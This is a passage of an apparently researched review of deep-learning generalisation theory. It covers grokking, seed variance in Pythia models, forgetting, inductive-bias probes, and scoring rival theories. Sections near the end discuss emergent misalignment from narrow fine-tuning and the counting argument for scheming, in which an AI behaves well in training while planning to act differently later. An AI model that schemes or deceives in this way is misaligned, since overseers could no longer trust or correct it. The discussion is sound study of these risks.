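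Varying the amount of data makes the theory easier to test. A memorising circuit has to store every additional sum, so it needs a larger norm to reach the same scores, while the general rule covers new sums without a larger norm. There should therefore be a critical data size below which memorising is more efficient. To measure the two circuits separately, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that the cosine rule produced over 95% of their output. The norm needed for a given score rose with the size of the data set in the first group and stayed the same in the second, although it varied a lot between random seeds.

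They then predicted two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. The first is ungrokking. If a network has already learned the general rule and then trains on only a small part of the same data, memorising becomes more efficient than using the rule, and the network should lose its ability to generalise. In their experiments, test accuracy fell abruptly from 100% to almost zero below a certain subset size, while training accuracy stayed perfect.

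Networks often forget an old task when they train on a new one, but here the researchers had only removed examples. The theory also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect the critical size, because changing it multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. The curves for different strengths almost coincided, and most of nine further tasks gave the same result. This is the best evidence for the theory, because a general tendency to forget would not be expected to produce a sharp threshold that stays the same whatever the strength of weight decay.

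The second effect is semi-grokking, in which a network trained near the critical size generalises late and only partly. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six clearly ended this way, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%. Others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. This result is weaker support for the theory, which also allowed one circuit to dominate in every run, so finding no semi-grokking would not have refuted it.

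The critical size also depended on a network's history. Networks that started with the general rule kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 sums, while one that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach that accuracy. Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

### Feature learning and rounding errors

Grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, though more slowly, and the efficiency theory as it stands cannot explain this. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may have an implicit bias that also favours efficient circuits, but they did not test this.

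Kumar and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. In lazy training, the network behaves like its initial neural tangent kernel and hardly changes which inputs it treats as similar. It can fit the training sums this way without learning the rule. The network learns features later, and begins to generalise as it does. Vyas and colleagues saw a milder version of this shift in their image classifier.

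This account does not need weight decay, and it addresses why the general circuit develops slowly, which Varma and colleagues leave open. It also fits the finding that very large starting weights can induce grokking on other kinds of data, since large starting weights tend to make training lazy. But it gives no obvious reason why a network that has already learned good features should lose them when training examples are removed. This account may explain the delay, while Varma and colleagues' account may explain which circuit the network ends up using.

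In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto and colleagues (2025) draw attention to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If there are two possible answers and the right one leads by 17 points, its probability is 1/(1 + e^−17), but in standard 32-bit arithmetic 1 + e^−17 rounds to exactly 1. The loss is then exactly zero, and the example stops contributing to training. A network that has memorised its data and keeps scaling up its scores could therefore stop learning before it finds the rule.

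On this view, weight decay helps by keeping the scores small enough for training to continue, whether or not one circuit is more efficient. The accounts make different predictions about networks trained without weight decay but with Prieto and colleagues' softmax, which avoids the rounding problem. If rounding is what prevents generalisation, these networks should generalise. The efficiency theory predicts this only if something else penalises large weights.

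### Prime numbers and other explanations after the fact

Jeffares and van der Schaar, who also co-wrote the paper on effective parameters, doubt that double descent or grokking warrants its own explanation. They note that double descent is absent from studies of large models and that attempts to find ordinary grokking in realistic settings have failed. Researchers who have produced grokking outside arithmetic have usually made the starting weights unusually large.

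In the mock theory of prime-valued weights, the link between primes and test performance held on average over ten random seeds, but it has a mundane explanation. In the grokking experiment, most weights start close to zero and round to 0, which is not prime. They grow later in training, when test accuracy also happens to rise. In the double-descent experiment, the number of primes also depends on the number of weights. Someone who took the theory seriously might add a useless penalty to control the number of primes.

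A theory of grokking based on the size of the weights is not much better than one based on primes, though it sounds more respectable. In the run that Varma and colleagues describe, the norm of the weights was falling before the network generalised, while in the prime-number example the weights were growing. Neither trend explains grokking by itself. The efficiency theory is better supported because it predicted the ungrokking that occurred when experimenters took data away, which a count of primes gives no reason to expect.

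Jeffares and van der Schaar respond to three objections. The first is that some research needs no justification beyond curiosity. They agree, but point out that most people in deep learning want their work to be useful eventually. The second is that researchers already study these curves for their wider implications. They reply that some do, but that many papers still explain a single curve in isolation, although they admit that this judgement is subjective. The third is that nobody can tell in advance which theory will prove useful. They answer that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that funding bodies rely on such estimates all the time.

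Researchers can use these curves to test broad theories of generalisation. Double descent shows that test error can fall again as a model grows, even after it has started to rise, so an engineer who relied on the U-shaped curve could stop enlarging the model too early. This finding led researchers to re-examine the bias-variance trade-off used to explain that curve. Grokking likewise led them to re-examine how they monitor training. Nanda and colleagues found that the general circuit grows steadily while test accuracy is still flat, so a sudden jump in accuracy need not mean a sudden change inside the network.

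## Evidence from large language models and its use in arguments about AI training

A researcher can train hundreds of one-layer transformers on a table of sums to see the effect of changing the data or the weight decay, but developers usually train a large language model only once because each run is so expensive. With a single run, nobody can tell whether a behaviour is typical of the training method or an accident of the random seed. If one seed in five led to some flaw, a developer who trained one model would have an 80% chance of missing it. Comparisons between large models are also hard to interpret, because the models usually differ in size, data and training settings at once.

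### Fifty runs of five small language models

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, retrained part of the Pythia family of language models to find out how much the random seed matters. The original family has ten models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion weights, with one run for each size. The new runs bring the five smallest sizes, up to 410 million weights, to ten seeds each. The seed determined both the starting weights and which data went into each training batch.

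Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, but the answers to individual questions often differed. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If a question has four options and models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. κ was higher, about 0.7, after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The researchers suspect the models were all defaulting to the same wrong answers at that stage. A theory tested on these models could therefore predict the average score well but give little information about which function a given run will learn.

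Two of the 50 runs, both among the ten largest models, had sudden spikes in training loss and then did much worse than the others of their size. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 56%, so we can't tell whether larger models are less stable. Statistics of the weights gave some warning. A model of training phases fitted to runs with 31 to 160 million weights could pick out the two bad runs at 410 million, though one fitted only to the smallest size could not. The method also needed at least 120,000 steps of the large run, by which time most of the money has been spent.

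Van der Wal and colleagues mention one set of repeated runs with larger models, ten with 7 billion weights each, but its makers have not released the intermediate versions. Most claims about large models therefore depend on extrapolation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that scaling laws, the formulas for how loss falls as models and data grow, hold for models with as few as 4 million weights, which train in under an hour on one graphics processor. But it also describes how researchers in 2020 mistakenly concluded from such experiments that developers should increase model size much faster than data, which left early language models undertrained. Later work traced the error to details that matter most in small models, such as whether to count the weights that represent individual tokens. Even when loss changes predictably with scale, a particular behaviour may not.

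### Does forgetting survive scale?

*Evidence Sets* graded catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability when it trains on something new, as definitely real and robust to scale with high confidence. Its condensed entry says that networks lose all predictive power on the old task. A reader disputed this grade by citing *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, in which Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained image classifiers on 14 million photographs, then trained them on five CIFAR-10 classes, and then on the other five. A vision transformer with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five classes, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%.

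*Evidence Sets* doubted that this was relevant, because the networks were told which group of classes each test image came from. With that information, one could avoid forgetting altogether by saving a copy of the network after each task. Ramasesh and colleagues had also run a test without this help. They kept the categories the same but changed their contents, so that "aquatic mammals" might mean beavers and dolphins first and otters and whales later. Larger pretrained models again forgot less, but size made no clear difference to networks trained from scratch, even when the researchers held back the pretrained networks so that both kinds started with the same accuracy.

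Results for language models are less consistent:

- *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that larger models kept more of their ability in languages absent from fine-tuning, but that forgetting became severe as the amount of fine-tuning data grew.
- *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that small models could lose up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones kept more.
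- *RL's Razor* (2025) found the same trade-off at every size between learning science questions and keeping older skills.
- *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting across most abilities, although smaller models did lose more of their ability to cite sources.

Even the earlier literature is hard to summarise. *RL's Razor* cites work by Luo and colleagues for the view that forgetting decreases with model size, while a table in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists a study by Luo and colleagues as finding that it increases. Anyone compiling a list from other people's summaries could record either finding.

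Much of the disagreement makes sense if the important quantity is spare capacity rather than size. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can hold at most about 3 megabytes. When such a model was pretrained on 100 billion tokens, far more than it could absorb, it could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. The same model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight instead had room for both. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. However, what the loss function rewarded made a bigger difference than size. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on old text almost eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity, even if the model had generated the "old" text itself.

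*A Deafening Silence* (2026) warns against reading too much into how little large models forget. In the Pythia family, forgetting fell from 3.1 nats at 160 million weights to 0.10 at 12 billion. An increase in loss of 3.1 nats means the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 22, and an increase of 0.10 means it falls by about 10%. But the largest models had also seen the least new text per weight, and the forgetting returned when their training was extended.

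These results count against the high-confidence grade and contradict the word "all" in the condensed entry, at least for large pretrained models. They don't show that scale eliminates forgetting. A better entry would state the amount of pretraining, the amount of new data per weight, and whether the loss includes any old data.

*Evidence Sets* also judged, with medium confidence, that SGD's ability to reach bad solutions from a bad start is robust to scale, and this grade needs the same treatment. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained small image classifiers first on random labels and then, for much longer, mostly on true ones. Narrow networks ended up clearly worse than networks of the same width that had seen true labels from the start, but in wide networks the difference nearly vanished. They also trained language models with 100 million, 500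 million and 1 billion weights, increasing the data along with the size. At all three sizes, models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish had a higher final loss on English than models that read English throughout. The harm therefore shrank when only the network grew, but persisted when the data grew too. The second comparison is closer to how developers scale up language models, although its early data were useful text and the models trained on English throughout had read more English.

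### Shuffled sentences

*Evidence Sets* also grades the finding that pretraining on sentences with shuffled words helps on later language tasks about as much as pretraining on ordinary text. The transformer pretrained on shuffled text did far better than one with no pretraining, but it was bad at predicting the next word of normal sentences, so it had not learned to put the words back in order. *Evidence Sets* judges with medium confidence that the effect is robust to scale, but notes credible evidence against this from a paper reporting that a language model comes to prefer linguistic rules over surface cues if it pretrains on enough text.

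Later work on English questions supports the doubt. The pretrained models in *Coloring the Blank Slate* usually moved the main clause's auxiliary, which can't be identified from a bag of words. Pretraining on ordered text had therefore taught them something about structure that the benchmarks in the shuffling experiment barely rewarded. A direct test of the grade would still require shuffled and ordered pretraining at several model sizes. But when models pretrained on shuffled and ordered text get nearly the same benchmark score, as they did in the original experiment, the score is poor evidence that either model uses grammar.

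### Probing what a model extrapolates to

One way around this is to look at how a pretrained model fills in gaps. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, designed an inductive-bias probe for data generated by a known underlying state. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the position on the board. The probe works as follows:

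1. Assign each possible state a random output of 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on a small set of move lists labelled this way.
3. Record its predictions for other move lists.
4. Repeat with new random outputs, and compare the predictions across all the repetitions.

The labels are arbitrary, so no single prediction is right or wrong. But two lists of moves that lead to the same board should always get the same prediction, and lists that lead to different boards should agree only by chance. Vafa and colleagues score each property from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1, for a perfect one. A model that gave every list the same prediction would score 1 on the first property and fail the second.

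They applied the probe to five architectures. The first figure in each cell of the table is for a network with random starting weights, and the second is for one pretrained to predict moves in 20 million games.

| Architecture | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with gated memory) | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
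| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba (a state-space model) | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

All five pretrained models produced legal moves about 90% of the time or more. Yet pretraining did not make the transformer more likely to treat identical boards alike, and it made every architecture worse at distinguishing different boards. The models did better on a simpler problem, tracking a position on a line of five squares. There, pretraining raised the transformer's score for treating identical positions alike from 0.27 to 0.48 and the LSTM's from 0.46 to 0.78.

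Models tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to draw the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This makes sense given the training objective, because telling such boards apart doesn't help a model that only has to name legal moves.

In a second test, they trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions in unseen solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When they applied the search to a comparison model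 that received the true masses and positions, it recovered Newton's law every time, so the search could find the law when a model's predictions followed it.

The probe measures what a model does after some fine-tuning, not what information it contains. Earlier researchers had trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Othello models and could read off the board. Both results can be true, just as image classifiers can hold more information about shape than they use. The models tested also cover one narrow domain and are much smaller than current language models. The results still refute the general claim that a network which predicts well enough must have learned the process that generated its data. Othello models with higher probe scores also did better on new tasks that depend on the board, so the probe measures something of practical use.

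### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change far more than the developer intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also makes it behave badly in response to unrelated questions. Many functions fit the fine-tuning data, including one that misbehaves only on the narrow task, so the broad change reflects inductive bias.

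To find out why the misalignment is broad, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, examined the training process, the original model and the data in turn. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow task to look for a solution that fitted the examples equally well without the broad misalignment, but found no strong example. This is evidence about which solutions ordinary training reaches, and much weaker evidence about which solutions exist. Chiang and colleagues, for example, constructed badly generalising networks that ordinary SGD did not find.

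The original model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, helped predict how misaligned the answer to that question would be afterwards. Part of the variation in misalignment across questions was therefore already present in the starting weights. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also compared how fine-tuning shifted the model's activity on the training prompts and on the test questions, and found moderate to high overlap between the two shifts. One plausible mechanism is that fine-tuning moves the model in a direction that many kinds of prompt share, much as a step of gradient descent mostly changes the weights that many examples have in common. The overlap is a correlation, so blocking the shared shift and checking whether the broad misbehaviour disappears would be a stronger test.

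### Training stories

Developers who say that a training method is safe are making a prediction about inductive bias, often without stating it. Hubinger proposed that they state it in what he calls a training story, which has two main parts. The training goal describes the kind of mechanism the developer wants the model to end up with, in more detail than "it gives good answers". The training rationale explains why the training process would produce that mechanism rather than another that gives equally good answers. One intended use of *Evidence Sets* was to refute such rationales.

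For the planetary model, the goal might be a network that computes orbits from Newton's law of gravity, and the rationale might be that any network that predicts orbits accurately will find this law because it is the simplest explanation of the data. Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted orbits accurately but did not generalise to forces in line with Newton's law, which contradicts the rationale. The result does not rule out the goal, because there are other ways to reach it. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network did recover the law of gravity from orbital data after researchers had built Newton's laws of motion into its architecture.

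Other entries contradict other stories. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, then fine-tunes it on medical records and assumes that it will still refuse. The findings on forgetting make that assumption unsafe, particularly if the second round of training is long and includes no examples of refusal. In general, an entry can refute a story only if the story covers the conditions of the experiment. For example, the bad solutions that SGD reached when it started from weights trained on random labels do not contradict a story about ordinary starting weights. Vague stories are hard to refute. The findings on emergent misalignment are unusually useful because the experiments use language models and ordinary fine-tuning, and they contradict any story that assumes training on a narrow task has only narrow effects.

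### The counting argument for scheming

The most disputed use of these findings concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training to further some aim of its own and plans to act differently once it can get away with it. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* considers a counting argument for expecting this. A model without hidden aims needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward in training, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since earning a high reward now would help it survive to pursue that goal later. More of the possible models with high reward are therefore schemers than non-schemers so, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone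 can explain why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. It argues that SGD should produce networks that overfit, because there are more ways to overfit than to generalise. Networks that generalise must compute fairly specific functions, whereas networks that overfit can do anything on new inputs. Their counterexample is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. The network generalised, although a function chosen at random from all those that fit the 992 examples would get only about 5,000 of the other sums right, because there are 19,999 possible answers.

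Belrose and Pope also claim that wider networks never generalise worse than narrow ones, which is too strong as a general rule. They restrict the claim in a footnote to one way of scaling the starting weights and learning rates, and Vyas and colleagues saw test error rise with width under another. Grokking is also an awkward case, because generalisation comes so late. But the parody depends only on the fact that trained networks usually do far better than a random choice among the functions that fit the training data, which hardly anyone disputes.

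Belrose and Pope trace the counting argument's mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility equal probability without a reason to favour some. The results of applying this rule depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Dividing a die's outcomes by face gives each face a probability of one sixth, but treating all orientations as equally likely would include those where the die rests on a corner, which almost never happens. Someone could defend the counting argument by applying indifference only to whatever is most fundamental and claiming that an AI's goals are more fundamental than its behaviour. Belrose and Pope reply that a goal is only a convenient description of patterns in behaviour. Experiments on inductive bias can do little to settle that philosophical dispute.

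#### Counting weights instead of functions

Several respondents accept that the parody's conclusion is false but deny that it refutes a properly stated counting argument. One argues in the comments on the essay that we should count settings of the weights, because simpler functions correspond to more of them. The experiments on randomly drawn networks support this premise. Counting weight settings therefore correctly predicts that networks will often generalise, so the parody fails. On this view, the argument for scheming might still succeed if schemers fill more of weight space than models with the intended goals.

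Another commenter asked what counting contributes to this version of the argument. Suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. When some possibilities are far more probable than others, the conclusion depends on how they are weighted and little on how many there are. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) allows for this in its general definition, under which we should expect an X if there are many more Xs than Ys, unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Knowledge of inductive biases could be such a reason. But no experiment described here measures how much of weight space schemers occupy, or how often training would reach them.

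Another reply is that overfitting and scheming show up differently in tests. A network that overfits gives wrong answers on held-out examples, which is how we know that most trained networks don't overfit badly. A capable schemer would give the right answers there too, to serve its purpose, so the success of deep learning on test data is much weaker evidence against scheming than against overfitting. This reply assumes a model that already understands its situation and can plan around it, and a defender of the parody might say that this concedes too much. Planning and deceiving also take computation that honest behaviour does not, so a training process that favours less computation would favour honesty, though nobody in the exchange could estimate how much.

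The commenters also discussed an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this. The failure shows that training can produce an unintended goal that fits the data. The fix counts against the idea that training is very unlikely to find the intended goal among countless alternatives, since a few examples that ruled out one alternative were enough. Neither result involves scheming, because the agent was far too simple for it.

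#### What the findings settle

The findings refute the strict counting argument as a general form of inference, because the number of functions that fit the training data does not determine which one training will find. They also leave the hazy version weak on its own, since the same reasoning once seemed to show that large networks must overfit. However, engineers worried about overfitting for decades and chose today's methods partly because they generalise. No one has yet searched in a comparable way for methods that avoid producing schemers, so the success against overfitting is weak evidence that training will avoid them.

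The findings also don't support the probability of perhaps 0.1% or less that Belrose and Pope, at the end of their essay, give for scheming emerging on its own. They offer two main reasons from inductive bias. The first is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly as the inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue. Yet *Evidence Sets* has several entries about adversarial examples, where a tiny alteration to an input reverses a network's decision. A tendency towards slow change on average does not rule out sudden changes on particular inputs. The second is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. But a language model can write its reasoning out and read it back, so the depth of a single pass doesn't limit the length of the chain. Arguments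 that schemers are simpler than honest models are no stronger, because the work on English questions showed that which rule counts as simpler can depend on the task for which one measures simplicity.

Many repeated training runs would be better evidence than any of these arguments. If researchers trained ten large models from different seeds and found no schemer, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs and a reliable way to recognise a schemer.

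## Scoring rival theories against one list of findings

Supporters of a theory can usually adjust it to fit one experiment that conflicts with it. A list of findings makes this harder, because the adjusted theory still has to fit every other entry. For example, one theory claims that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the training data. Limiting the claim to random starting weights reconciles it with Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which SGD began at a bad solution and stopped near it. But the limited claim still conflicts with Peleg and Hein's experiment, in which SGD started from random weights and generalised better than random sampling.

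### What theorists ask of a theory

Some theorists have listed requirements for a theory instead of findings. Chatterjee and Zielinski give seven requirements. One comes from the random-label experiment. A theory must explain both why a network generalises from real labels and why it can memorise random ones, so any bound has to depend on the data. Three come from Nagarajan and Kolter. A theory should explain why wider or deeper networks often have lower error, it should apply to the network that training actually produces (not a compressed, noisy or infinitely wide version), and the gap it predicts between training and test error should shrink as the training set grows. Chatterjee and Zielinski add that one explanation should cover both early stopping and training to the end. It should not rely on random batches, because networks trained on the whole data set at every step also generalise.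 Nor should it depend on one type of unit or task. A theory based on margins between classes, for instance, does not extend naturally to a network that predicts a temperature.

In this comparison, every rival theory fails at least one requirement. Theories of flat minima and small norms need a separate explanation for the start of training, when the generalisation gap is zero whatever the weights are. The kernel theory assumes infinite width or something similar. Earlier stability arguments assume that training uses each example only rarely, but a network trained that way could not memorise random labels.

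The objection to uniform convergence is partly about the amount of data. Computers store weights with finite precision, so the number of possible networks, N, is finite, and even the simple bound for a finite class works with enough examples. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights. At 32 bits each, ln N is about 570 million, and bounding the gap between training and test error at 50 percentage points would require over a billion training images, while ImageNet has 1.28 million.

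Chatterjee and Zielinski believe their own theory meets all seven requirements, though they admit that the effects of architecture need more work. They considered an eighth requirement, that a theory should treat networks with too few weights to fit the data the same way as networks with more than enough. They left it out because double descent might make it hard to satisfy.

Valle-Pérez and Louis also set seven requirements for any method of predicting error. Its predictions should change correctly with the complexity of the data, the size of the training set, the architecture and the optimiser. They should also be close to the true error, efficient to compute, and supported by a theorem whose assumptions hold. The table shows their verdicts on six families of bounds, where "open" means mixed results or too little evidence.

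| Family of bounds | Data | Training-set size | Architecture | Optimiser | Close to true error | Computable | Rigorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Margins and norms | Yes | Open | Open | Open | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neural tangent kernel | Yes | Open | No | Open | Open | Yes | Yes |
| Flatness | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
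| Data-dependent stability | Yes | Open | Open | No | Open | Yes | Open |
| Marginal likelihood | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Open | Open |

Their own marginal-likelihood bound gets the most passes. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of training examples, and they put the practical limit at about 100,000 examples. It clearly fails only on the optimiser, which they regard as a smaller influence on generalisation. The ranking would change if the list had separate entries for batch size, learning rate and momentum, and flatness would gain most. They also say that their marks have no formal definition and are only an aid to the reader.

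Simon and colleagues expect a theory that resembles physics, and they call it learning mechanics. They want it to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Fundamental" means that it starts from the rules of training and eventually explains any assumptions it makes. "Humble" means that it includes a description of where it stops working. These are goals for a mature science, and no experiment could show that a theory isn't intuitive.

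All three lists require a theory to match measurements of neural networks. The two lists of specific requirements also require it to respond correctly to the data, the size of the training set and the architecture, which alone rules out VC bounds. The three lists differ on simplifications such as infinite-width limits. Chatterjee and Zielinski reject these limits as explanations, Valle-Pérez and Louis use one to calculate their bound, and Simon and colleagues, including Arthur Jacot, who co-developed the neural tangent kernel, count them among the signs of progress.

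Each list of requirements suits its authors' own approach. This isn't necessarily bias, since people build theories around whatever they think most needs explaining, but it makes requirements a poor basis for comparing rival theories. Findings are a better basis because supporters of each theory can repeat the experiments.

### How much one finding counts

The value of a finding depends on how probable each theory makes it. For two theories, A and B,

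new odds of A against B = old odds × P(finding if A is true) / P(finding if B is true)

The likelihood ratio is a finding's probability under one theory divided by its probability under the other. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a finding has a probability of 0.9 under theory A and 0.8 under theory B. The ratio is 1.125, which would move someone from even odds to a 53% chance that A is the better theory. If another finding has a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.05 under B, the ratio is 12, and even odds become 92%. Ten independent findings of the first kind multiply the odds by only about 3.2, so a long list can provide less evidence than a single finding whose probability differs greatly between the theories.

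A theory that allows every result slowly becomes less probable relative to a rival that predicts the results correctly. The revised information bottleneck theory, for example, is compatible with both compression and its absence. If a theory assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two possible results, and a rival assigns 0.9 to the one that occurs, the likelihood ratio is 1.8 in the rival's favour. Five independent findings like that would multiply the rival's odds by about 19.

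Deep-learning theorists rarely state how probable a finding is under their theory, so whoever scores the theories has to estimate it. These estimates are least reliable for old findings. If theorists built every surviving theory to fit the random-label result, the likelihood ratio between any two of them will be close to 1 for that finding.

### Three papers on one benchmark

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the findings are independent. Suppose theory A predicts that an effect always occurs, while theory B gives it a 20% chance in any one experiment. There is also a 25% chance that the benchmark has some quirk that produces the effect whichever theory is true. (These numbers are invented too.)

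If one paper reports the effect, the probability of that report under B is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5 in favour of A. Three papers on three unrelated benchmarks would give 2.5³, or about 16. If all three use the same benchmark, the probability under B is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2³ = 0.256, and the ratio is about 3.9. More papers on that benchmark can't raise the ratio above 4, because the quirk, which has probability 0.25 under B, would explain them all, whereas two papers on unrelated benchmarks would give 6.25.

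Dziugaite and colleagues took their measures from the earlier study by Jiang and colleagues, and both studies used CIFAR-10 and the photographs of house numbers. Their agreement that the path norm does fairly well on average is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated studies would be. The data set clearly affects the results. On house numbers alone, Dziugaite and colleagues found measures that were fairly reliable in about 90% of their comparisons, but no measure was reliable on both data sets together.

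Shared methods cause the same problem. Valle-Pérez and Louis tested their bound on 95 combinations of architecture and data set, but they estimated the marginal likelihood with the same approximations every time, so one systematic error could affect all 95 results. A careful scorer would group entries that share data, code or approximations, and count each group as little more than one finding.

### Which premise failed?

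In 1906, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment in physics always tests a hypothesis together with every other premise behind the prediction, so a failed prediction does not show which of them is false.

An example with invented numbers shows which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. Suppose a theorist is 80% sure of a theory's core claim and 40% sure that real networks are wide enough for an infinite-width calculation to describe them. If both are true, an experiment will certainly give the predicted result. Otherwise, it has a 50% chance of doing so. Now suppose the experiment does not give the predicted result.

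| Core claim | Width premise | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 32% | 0% |
| True | False | 48% | 71% |
| False | True | 8% | 12% |
| False | False | 12% | 18% |

Confidence in the core claim falls only from 80% to 71%, while confidence in the width premise falls from 40% to 12%. The theorist is therefore right to blame the width premise, but only because it was already doubtful. If the theorist had been 95% sure of that premise, the same failure would have cut confidence in the core claim to about 17%.

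Valle-Pérez and Louis ran into this problem with their own bound. They proved that if a network's error falls as m^−β, where m is the number of training examples, the bound should eventually fall at the same rate. Under a further assumption, the ratio of bound to error should approach 1/(1 − β), which is 1.25 for β = 0.2 and 2 for β = 0.5. Across architectures and data sets, the values of β estimated from the bound rose and fell with the measured ones, as predicted, but did not match them. They suspect that one of the approximations caused the mismatch. They also could not tell whether the bound misranked architectures because of the approximations or because SGD really differs from random sampling.

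The bound misses the effects of width because the calculation treats every layer as infinitely wide. The theorem itself doesn't assume this, so the bound might capture those effects if someone could calculate the marginal likelihood of a finite network.

The best way to settle such cases is to repeat the test without the suspect assumption. Peleg and Hein did this by drawing the weights of finite networks at random, so their result cannot be an artefact of infinite width.

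### Rules that limit the escape

Auxiliary assumptions would let supporters rescue any theory indefinitely unless they also followed some rules.

A theory's supporters should state its scope in advance, because a limit they announce only after a failure is just an exception made for that failure. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory has limited scope, and give the example of a support vector machine, which chooses the boundary with the largest margin. With 10 features and 100,000 examples, it generalises because it has few features for so much data. If someone keeps adding features and it still generalises, that explanation no longer applies, and the large margin may explain the result instead. Both explanations are correct within their scope.

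Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, which means publishing a hypothesis, a method and a criterion for failure before running the experiment. Chatterjee and Zielinski came close to this when they ended their paper with predictions for others to check. One is that gradient descent on the whole of ImageNet, with a tiny learning rate, should still generalise to some extent. Another is that a learning system without continuous numbers, in which training examples vote on each change, could generalise well. They also predict that the generalisation gap cannot shrink during training if the learning rate is small enough. To register this last prediction, they would have to specify how small, because otherwise supporters could answer any failure by asking for a smaller rate.

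**An exception added after the fact should lower a theory's score, even if it is reasonable.** Suppose supporters would have accepted any of four exceptions equally readily, depending on which experiment failed. The theory's original probability should then be split equally among the four versions, so the surviving version starts with a quarter of it. Some exceptions are better than ad hoc repairs because they have testable consequences of their own. For example, if SGD samples fairly only from random starting weights, independent random starts should generalise about equally well.

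### Six theories and six findings

The table scores one claim from each theory. "Predicted" means the claim makes the finding likely, even if its supporters already knew the result. "Compatible" means the claim allows the finding but would also have allowed the opposite, and "+1" marks an exception. "Contradicted" means the claim, as worded here, makes the finding unlikely. "Untested" means the sources behind the table do not support any other mark, although someone may have run the test.

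| Claim | Networks can fit random labels | A bad start spoils plain SGD | SGD beats random sampling on small data sets | Extra width rarely hurts | Networks outperform their initial kernel | Grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capacity:** limited capacity keeps the gap small | Contradicted | Contradicted | Compatible | Contradicted | Untested | Contradicted |
| **Flat minima:** flatter solutions generalise better | Compatible | Untested | Untested | Compatible | Untested | Untested |
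| **Kernel:** a trained network behaves like its initial kernel | Compatible | Untested | Untested | Predicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
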